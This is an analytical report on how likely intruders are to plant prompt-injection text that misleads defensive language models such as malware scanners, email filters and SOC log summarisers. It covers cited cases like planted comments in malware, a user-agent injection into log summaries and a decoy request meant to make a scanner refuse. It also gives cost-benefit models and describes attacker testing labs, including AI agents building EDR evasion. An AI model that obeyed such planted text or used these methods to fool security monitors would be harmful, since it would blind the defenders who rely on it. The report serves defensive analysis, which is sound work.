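# How likely intruders are to target defensive language models

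## What is being targeted, and what "likely" means

Defensive language models are language models that organisations use to detect, sort, investigate or respond to attacks on their computer systems. They read suspicious files, emails, alerts and activity records, much of which intruders wrote. An intruder can therefore add a sentence to a file or a web request solely to mislead a model that reads it later. Security companies have found such sentences in real malware. It is far less clear how likely any given intruder is to plant one, partly because people use "likely" for several probabilities that can differ by orders of magnitude.

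### A web request with a note in it

Suppose an intruder probes a company's public website for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider pass commands to the site's database. Every web request has a user agent field, where a browser normally gives its name and version. The sender's software fills in this field, so it can hold any text. The intruder uses it for a short note, written in the style of a security administrator, saying that somebody has already checked the entry and found it harmless.

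The web server writes the request, including the note, into its log. Logs like this one, together with the event records that computers and networks produce, make up the organisation's telemetry. They flow to its security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor the organisation for intrusions and respond to them. In *To SOC or not to SOC*, David S, a senior security architect at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the usual arrangement. The central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which deserve investigation and which they can close.

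Some of the telemetry comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and can block programs. Cisco's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* explains that EDR assumes some threats will get past the front-line defences and have to be found inside. EDR records matter here because an intruder who has got inside also writes text into them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* puts EDR logs at the top of its list. These logs include recently run commands, which the intruder may have typed if the machine is compromised.

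Security teams use models because analysts have too much to read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a SIEM with too many logs and loose rules produces many false alarms, and that staff with "alert fatigue" then miss real incidents or get to them late. So in the example, a model reads the raw request instead of an analyst and returns a label (benign, suspicious, malicious), a summary or a recommended response.

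The intruder has used indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in data that a model will read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat box. Both work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material for analysis as one run of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC prefers to think of such a model as a confusable deputy, a system with legitimate authority that an outsider can trick into using that authority for him. The intruder in the example has no account at the company and no access to its SIEM, but he has put a few dozen words in front of a model whose label the analysts rely on.

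Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Their attacker has no credentials and knows only that some model sits downstream, without knowing its prompt. They point out that the text is easy to deliver, because a SOC routinely records hostile requests and a single request can carry both the attack and the note that excuses it. By contrast, someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that the victim's model visits the page.

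### Four kinds of target

"Defensive language model" covers systems that differ a good deal in what they read and in what they may do afterwards.

A file or code scanner takes a program, script or software package and returns a verdict, or helps an analyst work out what the code does. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes the usual design, in which a pipeline extracts text from the sample and submits it to a model. Talos uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for planting natural-language text in malware to influence this step. The intruder writes the whole file and so has plenty of room for such text, but the pipeline may pass only part of the file to the model, in which case the text's position matters. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) relays an account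 of spyware with the planted text at the top of the file, in a comment that the computer skips when it runs the program. This placement would suit tools that feed a model the beginning of a file.

An email filter decides whether a message goes to the inbox or to quarantine. It reads incoming mail automatically and bases its decision mostly on the subject, body, links and attachments, all of which the sender chooses. The Australian list of priority logs includes subject lines and attachment names from mail appliances, so a log-reading model may also read a subject line, even at a company whose email filter contains no model.

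In the opening example, the target is a model that summarises or sorts logs and alerts, usually for a person to read. The intruder can plant only short pieces of text, in places such as a user agent, a web address, a domain-name query or the username in a failed login. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports a test on one such real product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains cloud logs to customers. Tenable's researchers put text in the user-agent field of a request to a mock victim, and the assistant copied their phishing link into its summary of the log entry. Google has since changed the product so that log summaries no longer show clickable links. The goal in that test was to attack the person reading the summary, but planted text could also be used to hide an intrusion.

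Some agents can also act. Automated response is older than language models. The Australian guidance describes SOAR platforms (security orchestration, automation and response), which follow prepared "playbooks" to quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke credentials. An agent adds a model that chooses when to run them. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) uses such an assistant as its running example. It summarises alerts, fetches threat intelligence, recommends a severity and invokes playbooks. An intruder might want this agent to do nothing, or to do the wrong thing, since the Australian guidance notes that a misfiring automated response can itself disrupt services. The concern grows as the agent is given more authority, and Check Point Research asks how far anyone should trust a model that reads hostile input, has the final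 say on the verdict and may also run commands on a client's machine.

Real products can fit more than one of these categories. A code scanner whose verdict automatically blocks or releases a file is taking action, even if nobody sells it as an agent. The useful questions about any particular system are which intruder-written text reaches the model and what the system then does without human involvement.

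### Mass criminals, targeted criminals and state groups

Intruders differ in how many victims they pursue and how much they care about each.

Criminals who attack in bulk send the same email, file or probe to thousands of victims and profit from the small share that respond. They rarely know what software any one victim runs. If they plant text, they plant it everywhere, for any model that might read it. Tenable describes a version of this that plants text in logs. Because the sender needs no login, an attacker could "spray" requests at every public-facing service in Google's cloud instead of picking a target.

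Criminals who pick specific victims, such as the crews who break into a company and hold its data to ransom, spend days or weeks on each one. They run many commands inside the victim's network, which leaves a long trail in one SOC's telemetry. Having a single alert closed can help them a lot. They also have a reason to find out which security products the victim uses.

State groups work for a government or in line with its interests, often for espionage, and many need to stay unnoticed for months. The one clear example so far of such a group targeting a defensive model is crude, although groups that need stealth might be expected to write careful, customised text or none at all. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script it used against a target in Ukraine, apparently so that a model-based scanner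 would refuse to read further. ESET calls the technique very simple.

Attackers' skill is separate from their motive. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* sorts attackers who use AI into novices and sophisticated actors, and both can appear in any of the three groups. Planting text takes hardly any skill because attackers can copy it. Fetterman found one planted comment, word for word, in nine other scripts, which ranged from simple to advanced and came from at least four separate actors.

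### Attempt, reach and effect

An intruder makes an *attempt* by planting the text. The attempt has *reach* if a model reads the text, and an *effect* if the model's output changes in the intruder's favour. People who report an attempt do not always say whether it had reach or an effect.

Unlike ordinary evasion, an attempt is aimed at a language model. Intruders have always used ordinary evasion, such as logging in with stolen passwords, packing a file so that its contents are unreadable, or switching off EDR. ESET mentions a borderline case, a software package whose author repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The repeated phrase is hardly an instruction, but it makes sense only as a move against a model, so it counts as an attempt.

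Reach depends on the defender's pipeline. The text has to survive any cutting, filtering or selective extraction, and the pipeline has to pass what remains to a model. Sometimes a person also has to act. In Tenable's test, nothing happened until the victim pressed a button to have the log entry explained, or asked the assistant a question that sent it to the logs. If the same text had been in the log of a customer who never used the assistant, it would have been an attempt that never reached a model.

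Effect is the hardest of the three to define. A false "benign" label is the obvious form, but Pandey and Bhujang show that counting labels can miss a great deal. In one of their conditions, where the model wrote summaries and its prompt had no protections, planted text that imitated the log's formatting never produced an explicit benign label, but in 96% of cases the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. When a scanner refuses to analyse a file, the effect depends on the pipeline. The intruder succeeds if the pipeline lets the file through, but draws attention to himself if it holds the file for a human. ESET advises treating a missing answer as a reason for a further check, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

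An attempt can also *backfire*, meaning that the planted text itself makes the activity more likely to be flagged. Fetterman argues that text meant for a model has to be in plain language and is therefore always detectable. That may be too strong in practice, because somebody has to be looking for the text, but it does mean that an attempt can leave the intruder worse off than planting nothing.

A real effect may still not lead to a successful intrusion, because other rules may fire or an analyst may disagree with the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues set a stricter standard for testers, under which a bad output counts as a successful attack only if the attacker had a feasible path, the system's behaviour observably changed, and something the system was there to protect, such as the accurate triage of incidents, was violated. A wrong severity score that a human corrects a minute later would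 be an effect in the sense above, but it would probably not meet their standard.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Intruders are likely to target defensive models" can mean that some intruder will try it, that a particular intrusion contains an attempt, or that an attempt will succeed against a particular defender. The example below, whose first two inputs are invented, shows how much the probabilities of these differ.

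If a share *a* of intrusions contains planted text, the chance of at least one attempt in *n* independent intrusions is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With a share of one in 1,000 and 5,000 intrusions, that chance is 99.3%, so it is close to certain that some intruder will try. The chance that any one intrusion contains an attempt is still only 0.1%.

Success also requires that a model reads the text, with probability *r*, and that its output then shifts in the intruder's favor, with probability *e*. This estimate assumes that *r* is one half and *e* is 35%. The best techniques steered the outcome roughly 35% of the time in Fetterman's test runs, so that figure is generous for an average attempt.

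| Claim | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some intruder among 5,000 will try | 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ | 99.3% |
| This intrusion contains an attempt | *a* | 0.1% |
| An attempt, once made here, will have an effect | *r* × *e* | 17.5% |
| This intrusion contains an attempt that has an effect | *a* × *r* × *e* | about 1 in 5,700 |

The last two rows are both natural readings of "an attempt will succeed here", but their values differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone deciding whether to harden a model against planted text needs both the third and fourth rows, while someone dividing a security budget mostly needs the fourth, alongside the same figure for stolen passwords.

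The formula in the top row assumes that intruders decide independently, and Fetterman's copied comment suggests that they do not. When intruders share code, attempts come in bunches, with none for a long while and then many at once. For the same average rate, this lowers the chance of seeing at least one attempt and makes the rate in any single intrusion depend on whose tools the intruder borrowed. One intrusion may also involve a dozen files and many thousands of log lines, so a rate per file has to be converted before it can be used as a rate per intrusion.

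### Which evidence bears on which number

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Economic reasoning compares the cost of an attempt with its possible gain, and can show which intruders have a motive and against which targets. It can indicate what makes attempts more or less likely, but not how often they happen. Other evidence concerns what intruders know and whether they can do offline testing (trying the text on their own copy of the defender's product or model, or through their own account). This evidence bears on *a*, because people invest more readily in something they can check, and on *e*, because testing lets them improve the text.

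Deployment surveys and pipeline studies are the main source for *r*. They can show how many organisations have deployed a model and which fields or parts of a file it sees. Controlled experiments measure *e* but not *a*, since the experimenter plants the text every time. Their results also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang, who tested one small model, gpt-4o-mini, on synthetic logs, call their own results a snapshot.

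Observed attempts are the only direct evidence that intruders target defensive language models. Fetterman's collection holds 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, which shows that some intruders have tried. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many malicious files somebody searched to find those samples, and a collection of files would still miss text planted in logs or emails. A sample also doesn't show whether the attempt worked. The attempt in Check Point's *AI Evasion*, which the company presents as the first documented case of its kind, did not succeed.

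Incident data show how intruders get past defenders now, and therefore how much they need a new method. The history of earlier automated defences, such as spam filters and antivirus software, gives a rough idea of how long intruders take to adapt once a defence is common enough to get in their way. Experts can draw on all of this and on unpublished casework, but a forecast is of little use unless the expert says which row of the table it is about.

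## Economic reasoning: when an attempt is worth the intruder's trouble

An intruder can write a sentence into a file or a web request with almost no effort, but the sentence can give him away, and in many intrusions no model would have read it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, accept the usual premise that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. For planted text, the main drawback is the risk of exposure.

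### A formula for the gain

For one target, the intruder's expected gain from planting text is roughly

*a* × *r* × *s* × *V* − *d* × *L* − *c*

where

- *a* is the share of targets that run a defensive language model,
- *r* is the chance that such a model reads the text,
- *s* is the chance that reading it changes a verdict that would have gone against the intruder,
- *V* is what that change is worth to him,
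- *d* is the added chance that the text gets his activity flagged,
- *L* is what he then loses, and
- *c* is the cost of planting the text, per target.

The letters *a* and *r* have different meanings here than in the previous section's table, where *a* was the share of intrusions with planted text and *r* also included the chance that the defender had a model.

Suppose that 30% of targets run a model, that the text reaches it half the time, and that *s* is 0.35, the success rate of the best techniques in Fetterman's test runs. The text then saves the intruder at about one target in nineteen (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.0525). If *c* is near zero and *V* equals *L*, the attempt is worthwhile only if *d* is below about 5%.

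That threshold depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If 10% of targets run a model, the text reaches it 20% of the time and it changes 5% of verdicts, the product is 0.001. With 60%, 90% and 50%, it is 0.27. The highest risk of exposure worth accepting could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 27%, even if *V* and *L* are equal. So the formula can't settle whether attempts are worthwhile in general. It is more useful for comparing intruders by how much they have to gain or lose.

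### How planted text gives an intruder away

Text can backfire when the model that reads it treats it as a sign of malice. Even where there is no model, a simple rule can match the wording, and an analyst can read it. Rob_P (2025) published a query in *Month of Google TI Search* that uses phrases typical of such text to find malicious files in Google's threat-intelligence service. A search like this can also connect files from different victims if the intruder reused a sentence. *L* may then include the intruder's access to victims who had noticed nothing.

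Where the exposure comes from matters for the arithmetic. Suppose that only a model can react to the text, and let *b* be the chance that reading it turns a clean verdict into a flag. Then *d* = *a* × *r* × *b*, and the gain, leaving out *c*, becomes

*a* × *r* × (*s* × *V* − *b* × *L*)

Whether this is positive depends on the particular model, not on *a* or *r*. Wider adoption of models increases the size of the expected gain or loss but doesn't change its sign. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that planted comments lowered one model's detection rate and, in large numbers, raised another's.

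Rules and searches are different because they put an intruder at risk at every target, including the many where no model could have helped him. While few defenders use models, an attempt rarely benefits him. As more defenders adopt models, trying can become worth the risk, provided that defenders don't get better at searching in the meantime.

### What ordinary evasion leaves for the model

The calculation so far assumes that, without planted text, the model would catch the intruder every time, but often it wouldn't. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like its owner may never raise an alert, in which case there is no bad verdict to change and planted text can only hurt him.

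Let *q* be the chance that the model would have flagged the activity without the text. The text can help only in those cases, and can backfire only in the rest. Where a model reads it, the attempt pays if

*q* × *s* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *L*

If *V* = *L* and *s* = 0.35 again, an attempt at *q* = 0.9 is worthwhile whatever the chance of backfire, *b*, because the intruder was very likely to be caught anyway. At *q* = 0.5, it is worthwhile only if *b* is below 35%, and at *q* = 0.1, only if *b* is below about 4%. Planted text is therefore most useful in crude, noisy malware and least useful to an intruder who already has good ordinary evasion.

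An intruder can combine added text with other methods. Fetterman describes the text as aimed at a layer above the one that packing and anti-debugging checks target. But the methods can interfere with each other. Packing a file hides its contents from a model too, so any planted sentence has to sit outside the packed part, where a rule can find it. An intruder who can pad a file with enough harmless code may also gain little from adding text. In Cloudflare's tests, detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files of more than 3 MB, with or without planted comments, because harmless library code crowded out the malicious part.

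### Attackers who avoid work

Allodi and Massacci (2015) argued in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* against the assumption that attackers will eventually exploit any flaw they can. They modeled an attacker with limited resources who has to choose when to build a new attack and when to keep using an old one.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this into a theory of timing. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, has a large one-off cost, *F*. Its income then shrinks as victims patch their machines. If there are *N* machines and each compromised one brings in *R*, the attacker puts off a new exploit as long as

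*F* / (*R* × *N*) > *g* × *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)

Here *g* is the extra share of machines the new exploit would reach, *λ* is the rate at which defenders patch, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. He waits if the exploit is expensive or adds few machines to those he can already reach.

Allodi and colleagues tested the theory on attacks that Symantec's security products recorded on more than a million machines, using data collected in 2013. Attackers mostly used one exploit per software version. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the researchers concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, and the data cover only mass attacks seen by one company.

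The study found one exception to attackers' habit of sticking with old tools, and this is its most relevant finding for planted text. Attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, although the second could have added few new machines, if any. The second exploit's published code was essentially the first's with the variables renamed, so using it took almost no extra work. A copied sentence is much closer to this second exploit than to a new one. The habit is therefore weak evidence that attackers won't plant copied text, and better evidence that they won't plant tailored text, which takes research and testing.

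The theory also stops being informative when the cost reaches zero. An attacker might adopt a free exploit at any time, even if it achieved little, so the theory would again allow for the all-powerful attacker it was supposed to replace. The theory assumes that attackers can keep disguising an old exploit at almost no cost, and Allodi and colleagues say they would have to revise it if defenders widely deployed tools that recognised every variant. Language models may be a step towards such tools. If so, they give attackers a reason to look for new methods while also presenting a new target.

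### Mass campaigns

Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a money-making attack is worthwhile only if its average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds its cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets costs much less than twice as much, or C(2*N*) ≪ 2C(*N*). Spam is scalable, but messages researched for each recipient are not, because each new recipient costs as much as the last.

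Copied text adds almost nothing to the cost of an attack that already scales, so even a small return can justify it. In a hypothetical campaign of a million emails, filters would block 600,000, and each delivered email would earn one cent on average. With the inputs used earlier, planted text would get 5.25% of the blocked emails delivered. Those 31,500 emails would earn $315 for perhaps an hour's writing.

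Emails that share a sentence can all fail at once. Suppose every filter gains a rule against the sentence halfway through the campaign. The sender keeps 15,750 rescued emails from the first half but loses 200,000 from the second that would have got through without the sentence. On these numbers, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of such a rule is below about 15%. This scenario is close to a worst case, since a sender who notices the drop can reword or remove the sentence. Still, it shows why a small *d* for each email can mislead when the emails share a text. Herley points out more generally that scalable attacks are very visible and alert both defenders and rival attackers.

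He also warns against treating a small cost as zero. If an attack cost nothing, attackers would use it on everyone constantly, and there would be more spam than there is. By the same argument, if planted text were free and reliably useful, most malware would carry it. Fetterman collected 84 samples in eighteen months, which suggests that most malware doesn't, although nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. The most likely explanations are that the benefit is small, the risk of exposure is real, or most criminals haven't thought of it.

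The economics differ for text written for one company's model. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of passwords based on a dog's name. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth. The difficulty is picking targets. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs to profit from one attempt in 20, he needs an outward sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. A model that closes alerts without human review would make a company a good target, but it may leave few outward signs.

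In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that putting effort into individual victims is profitable only where value is high, visible and concentrated in a few victims. Crews that hold a large company's data to ransom can meet this condition, and an hour spent on the company's defensive model adds little to the work they already put into each victim.

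### One text for many products

An intruder could avoid tailoring an attack to each defender if many defenders relied on the same model. The argument comes from an older debate about operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which most computers shared the same flaws. Extra computers offered no protection against an attack that could reach them all. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that the worms Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

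Applying this to language models is an inference, but the mechanism is plausible. Security companies can build many products on a few underlying models, so a text that misleads one product might also mislead others. Suppose a text has a 35% chance of working against the model the intruder wrote it for and a 5% chance against any other. If that model is behind 80% of products, the average *s* is 29%. If it is behind 10%, the average is 8%. With the earlier values for *a* and *r*, the highest risk of exposure worth accepting is 4.4% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. A shared model also lets an intruder use the results of the same testing against more victims, which makes testing worth the effort.

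Grosse and colleagues note that an attacker can compute an evasion attack on one classifier and transfer it to another that he can't access. But the analogy with Windows is loose. A worm either runs on a machine or doesn't, whereas the effect of a sentence depends on the product's prompt, which parts of the file the product extracts and how it uses the answer. Cloudflare's opposite results for different models suggest that text that helps an attacker against one model can hurt him against another. Sharing a model can also help defenders, because one improvement to it may protect every product built on it.

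In *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the commentator Gartenberg gives a simpler reply to the monoculture argument, saying that any popular system will attract attackers, whatever else is on the market. Both sides could be right about defensive models. Popularity raises *a* and gives intruders a reason to try, while uniformity raises the average *s* and lets them reuse what they learn. Either way, a dominant model would probably make attempts more common and more clustered in time.

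### Intruders who need to stay hidden

An intruder who has spent months getting into a ministry may lose all that work if one analyst becomes suspicious, so for him *L* is many times *V*. With the original product of 0.0525 and no cost of planting, the highest acceptable *d* is as follows.

| Loss from exposure | Highest *d* at which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| One tenth of *V* | 52.5% |
| Equal to *V* | 5.25% |
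| 10 times *V* | about 0.5% |
| 50 times *V* | about 0.1% |

Good reconnaissance improves the intruder's chances, but not enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If he knows that his target runs a model (*a* = 1) and is fairly sure it will read the text (*r* = 0.9), the product rises to 0.315. With a loss of 50 times *V*, he can still accept only a 0.6% chance of exposure. He would need a text that almost never looks suspicious, or a model already so close to catching him that he has little left to lose.

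This suggests that groups that depend on stealth should rarely plant text, yet UAC-0099, the Russia-aligned group behind the GuardBreaker script, did so. The group's role may explain why. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), researchers had previously seen UAC-0099 gain initial access to networks and hand the validated targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The script's job was to download and install other malware, and losing a script at this stage does much less damage to an operation than losing a spy's long-established foothold. Ukraine's computer emergency team had also described the infection chain in July, before ESET's finding became public, so parts of it may no longer have been worth protecting.

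On the other hand, the script installs MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses, so a defender who catches it learns who is behind the intrusion. One case can't show whether *L* was low or the group misjudged the risk. It does suggest that *L* depends on the stage of the intrusion as much as on the type of intruder. The same state group might plant text in a disposable script but never in the tool it uses to keep its access.

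### Terms that move together

Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are independent, and here they probably aren't. Large organisations may have both more to steal and more reason to buy a model. If the 30% of targets with models hold 80% of the total value, the average prize at those targets is 2.7 times the overall average. The first term of the formula, *a* × *r* × *s* × *V*, is then also 2.7 times as large, although *a* hasn't changed.

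The value of misleading a model, *V*, depends on how much the model's verdict decides. It may be high if a false "benign" label closes an alert for good, and zero if three other checks follow. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president of artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defense may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Companies that take this view will keep *V* low even if their models are easy to mislead, while companies that replace their analysts with models will raise it.

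The terms also depend on what intruders do. After a burst of attempts, defenders would search for the text, which raises *d*, and harden their models, which lowers *s*. An intruder who moves early may therefore do better than one who waits for proof that the method works. Estimates of *s* made before attempts are common will probably be too high for later attempts that use the same text.

Researchers can measure *s* and *b* for a given model and text, and surveys can narrow down *a*. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* cites a survey in which 55% of organisations said they used AI for threat detection, though that AI may not be a language model. The figures for *V* and *L* are in the intruder's accounts, which outsiders hardly ever see.

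### Intruders who don't do the sums

Some intruders make an attempt without calculating what they'd gain. The comment that Fetterman found in nine other scripts is addressed to automated readers and describes the script as merely generating prime numbers. This wasn't true of the original malware, and the copiers didn't adapt the claim to their own code. They may have judged that the comment was worth including, but it looks more like imitation, which can spread a text that never worked.

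Curiosity is another motive. Luke Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security told IT Brew that phishers had begun to hide long, harmless passages in their emails, including an entire romance novel, apparently to make them look innocent to an AI filter. He hadn't seen the trick work, and thought the senders were testing what they could get away with. This could be rational, since even a failed test can be useful to a sender with millions of emails still to send, but the formula counts only the gain from the current attempt. Other people aren't after money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found pranks among the instructions to AI agents on the web, and Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers whose reward is admiration on hacker forums.

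Intruders may also stop making this decision themselves, because a tool that writes malware could add a note to defensive models by default, just as some software adds a licence notice to every file. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) analysed more than 400 malware samples that involve AI in some way, some with code written by a language model, but these samples aren't evidence that any tool adds such notes. If a popular tool did, its developer would have considered once, or never, whether the note was worth adding, and thousands of intruders might plant it without knowing it was there.

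## Evidence on what intruders know and can test beforehand

An intruder who puts the same sentence in every file doesn't need to know anything about the victims. To write text that works on a particular defender's model, an intruder has to learn that the model exists and find something similar to test it on. Ransomware crews have done both with ordinary security products for years, but there is much less evidence that anyone does so with defensive language models.

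### Learning which products a defender uses

Some information about an organization's defenses is public. Security vendors publish case studies that name their customers, and companies that advertise for SOC analysts often list the products the new analyst will use. Vendors that handle customers' data also commonly publish lists of their subcontractors, which can include the supplier of a language model. An intruder could learn from a case study that a hospital uses a certain vendor, then find out from the vendor's list whose models it uses. He still wouldn't know which of the supplier's models processes the hospital's alerts, or whether the hospital has turned on the vendor's language model feature.

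Intruders may also learn about a network's defenses from access brokers, who break into networks and sell the way in. A broker's listing can name the network's security software, because buyers want to know what they will have to get past. The threat-intelligence company KELA (2022) found in leaked chats from the ransomware group Conti that the group used access brokers.

It is hard to tell how often intruders use any of these routes, since activities like reading a job advertisement leave no trace on the victim's systems. Leaked chats do show that one crew, Conti, paid for research. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti had access to tens of thousands of hacked PCs on an average day and subscribed to services that helped it pick out the ones inside large corporate networks. In October 2021 a member asked for subscriptions to two business databases, which hold details of companies'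 insurance, earnings and executives. Staff who could look up a victim's insurance could also have looked up its security vendors, but Krebs describes only financial uses.

Checks after entry are better documented. EDR software leaves programs, drivers and settings on each computer it protects, and an intruder who controls the computer can look for them. Kroll's *Black Basta* describes a tool used by the ransomware group of that name, which searches the Windows registry, a database of settings, for common EDR products by name and tries to remove any it finds. In leaked chats, the group also discussed how to disable or evade EDR and mentioned CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Bitdefender, Kaspersky and Sophos, according to Security Boulevard's *Inside the Minds of Cybercriminals* (2025). Such checks are probably routine among ransomware crews, because a tool that switches off EDR has to find it first,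 but these cases are too few to estimate how often the checks happen.

A registry check is much less useful for finding a language model. A model that reads EDR alerts usually runs on the vendor's or the SOC's servers, so it leaves nothing on the victim's computers. The intruder may recognise the EDR product and know from the vendor's marketing that it sells an AI assistant, but would still have to guess whether this customer bought the assistant or pays another company to monitor its alerts with a different model.

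### An established trade in testing

Testing malware against security products before using it is an old and well-organised practice. Counter-antivirus services sell reports on which antivirus programs detect a file the customer submits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes one that ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. One customer used it to test malware with which thieves then stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's stores. Another, the developer of the Citadel malware, connected the service to his toolkit so that users could scan their files without visiting the website.

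Customers were also paying for secrecy. Legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies, whereas Scan4you promised that it wouldn't.

The trade continued after the operator's conviction. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains that offered counter-antivirus tools and "crypting", which disguises malware from antivirus programs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups. The Record reported that Dutch police described one of the services, AVCheck, as among the largest of its kind in the world.

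Some crews prefer to test malware on their own copies of security products. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists testing malware against commercial antivirus and EDR as one reason attackers acquire software. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* describes Conti staff called "testers", who ran malware against security products, and "crypters", who rewrote it until it passed. Krebs reports that the group budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security tools, partly for continuous testing and partly to protect its own computers. Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, so even $10,000 a month would have been less than 0.1% of its revenue.

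Access was a bigger obstacle for Conti than money. *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, by Jones, gives Sophos's account of one attempt. Conti signed up for a free trial of Sophos's endpoint product, then tried to buy the full version in May 2020 through an invented company, DocSoft, supposedly based in Kyiv. Sophos found the account suspicious and asked for a video call, and the group gave up. But Check Point Research found that a third party had bought at least one other product for Conti and charged it a large premium. Jones writes that Sophos doesn't try harder to keep criminals out of free trials because doing so could shut out real customers, and because the company learns from what the criminals test.

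Criminals can now rent access to security tools as well. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* reports that ransomware operators have looked for ways to get into or abuse the company's platform, and Lawfare quotes SentinelOne as describing an "increasingly mature and active underground economy" in access to such tools. According to SecurityWeek, the main ways in are renting access from specialists, using stolen logins, and paying insiders, some of whom have been offered more than $20,000. A group called Nitrogen impersonates real companies to obtain licences.

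The same trade could let intruders test planted text. Someone who rents a working account for a security product may also get the vendor's AI assistant, with its real prompt and its real selection of data. This would be a much better test than asking a public chatbot to judge a file. It would be harder to keep secret than a scan at Scan4you, because every test of a hosted assistant sends the text to the vendor's servers. An intruder who wants privacy can run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, but the defender may use a different one.

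### Testing on the victim's own account

At least one intruder has tested a tool inside a victim's security account. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes an extortionist who bought access to a company's network from a broker. He installed an old version of Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' EDR product, on a virtual machine and used it to test a bypass tool. According to Anvilogic, the extortionist's machines were connected to the victim's Cortex XDR account. This let Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, observe his tools and processes.

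This would be close to an ideal test for someone who wants to mislead a defensive model, since alerts from the added machine might go to the same model as the victim's real alerts. But he would also need access to the management console to read the model's answers. Testing on a live account risks exposing him before the attack begins, and an intruder who needs to stay hidden may not accept that risk. The gain formula doesn't include it, because it covers only exposure at the moment of the attempt.

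In May 2026, Sophos discovered a much larger operation in a similar way. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, an unfamiliar computer had appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts for malicious files in a folder named "test". The computer belonged to an operator whom Sophos tracks as STAC6994, and it held records of a lab for developing malware that EDR wouldn't catch.

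The lab had three virtual machines running Windows Server 2022. One had Sophos's EDR agent, one had CrowdStrike's, and the third had no EDR and served as a control. A fourth machine, running Ubuntu, hosted the server that controlled the malware. The operator also tested against Windows Defender, the protection built into Windows.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that about a dozen AI agents worked in the lab. One, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled core operations and set rules for the others, which tested malware, set up machines and wrote documentation. The operator instructed the agents to read published security research, extract the attack techniques, reproduce and test each one in the lab, and report the results. For each test, a Python program wrapped the malicious code in different layers of encryption and disguise. A person reviewed the results between rounds,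 and the operation produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos believes that the agents cut weeks of work to days. It also found that the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

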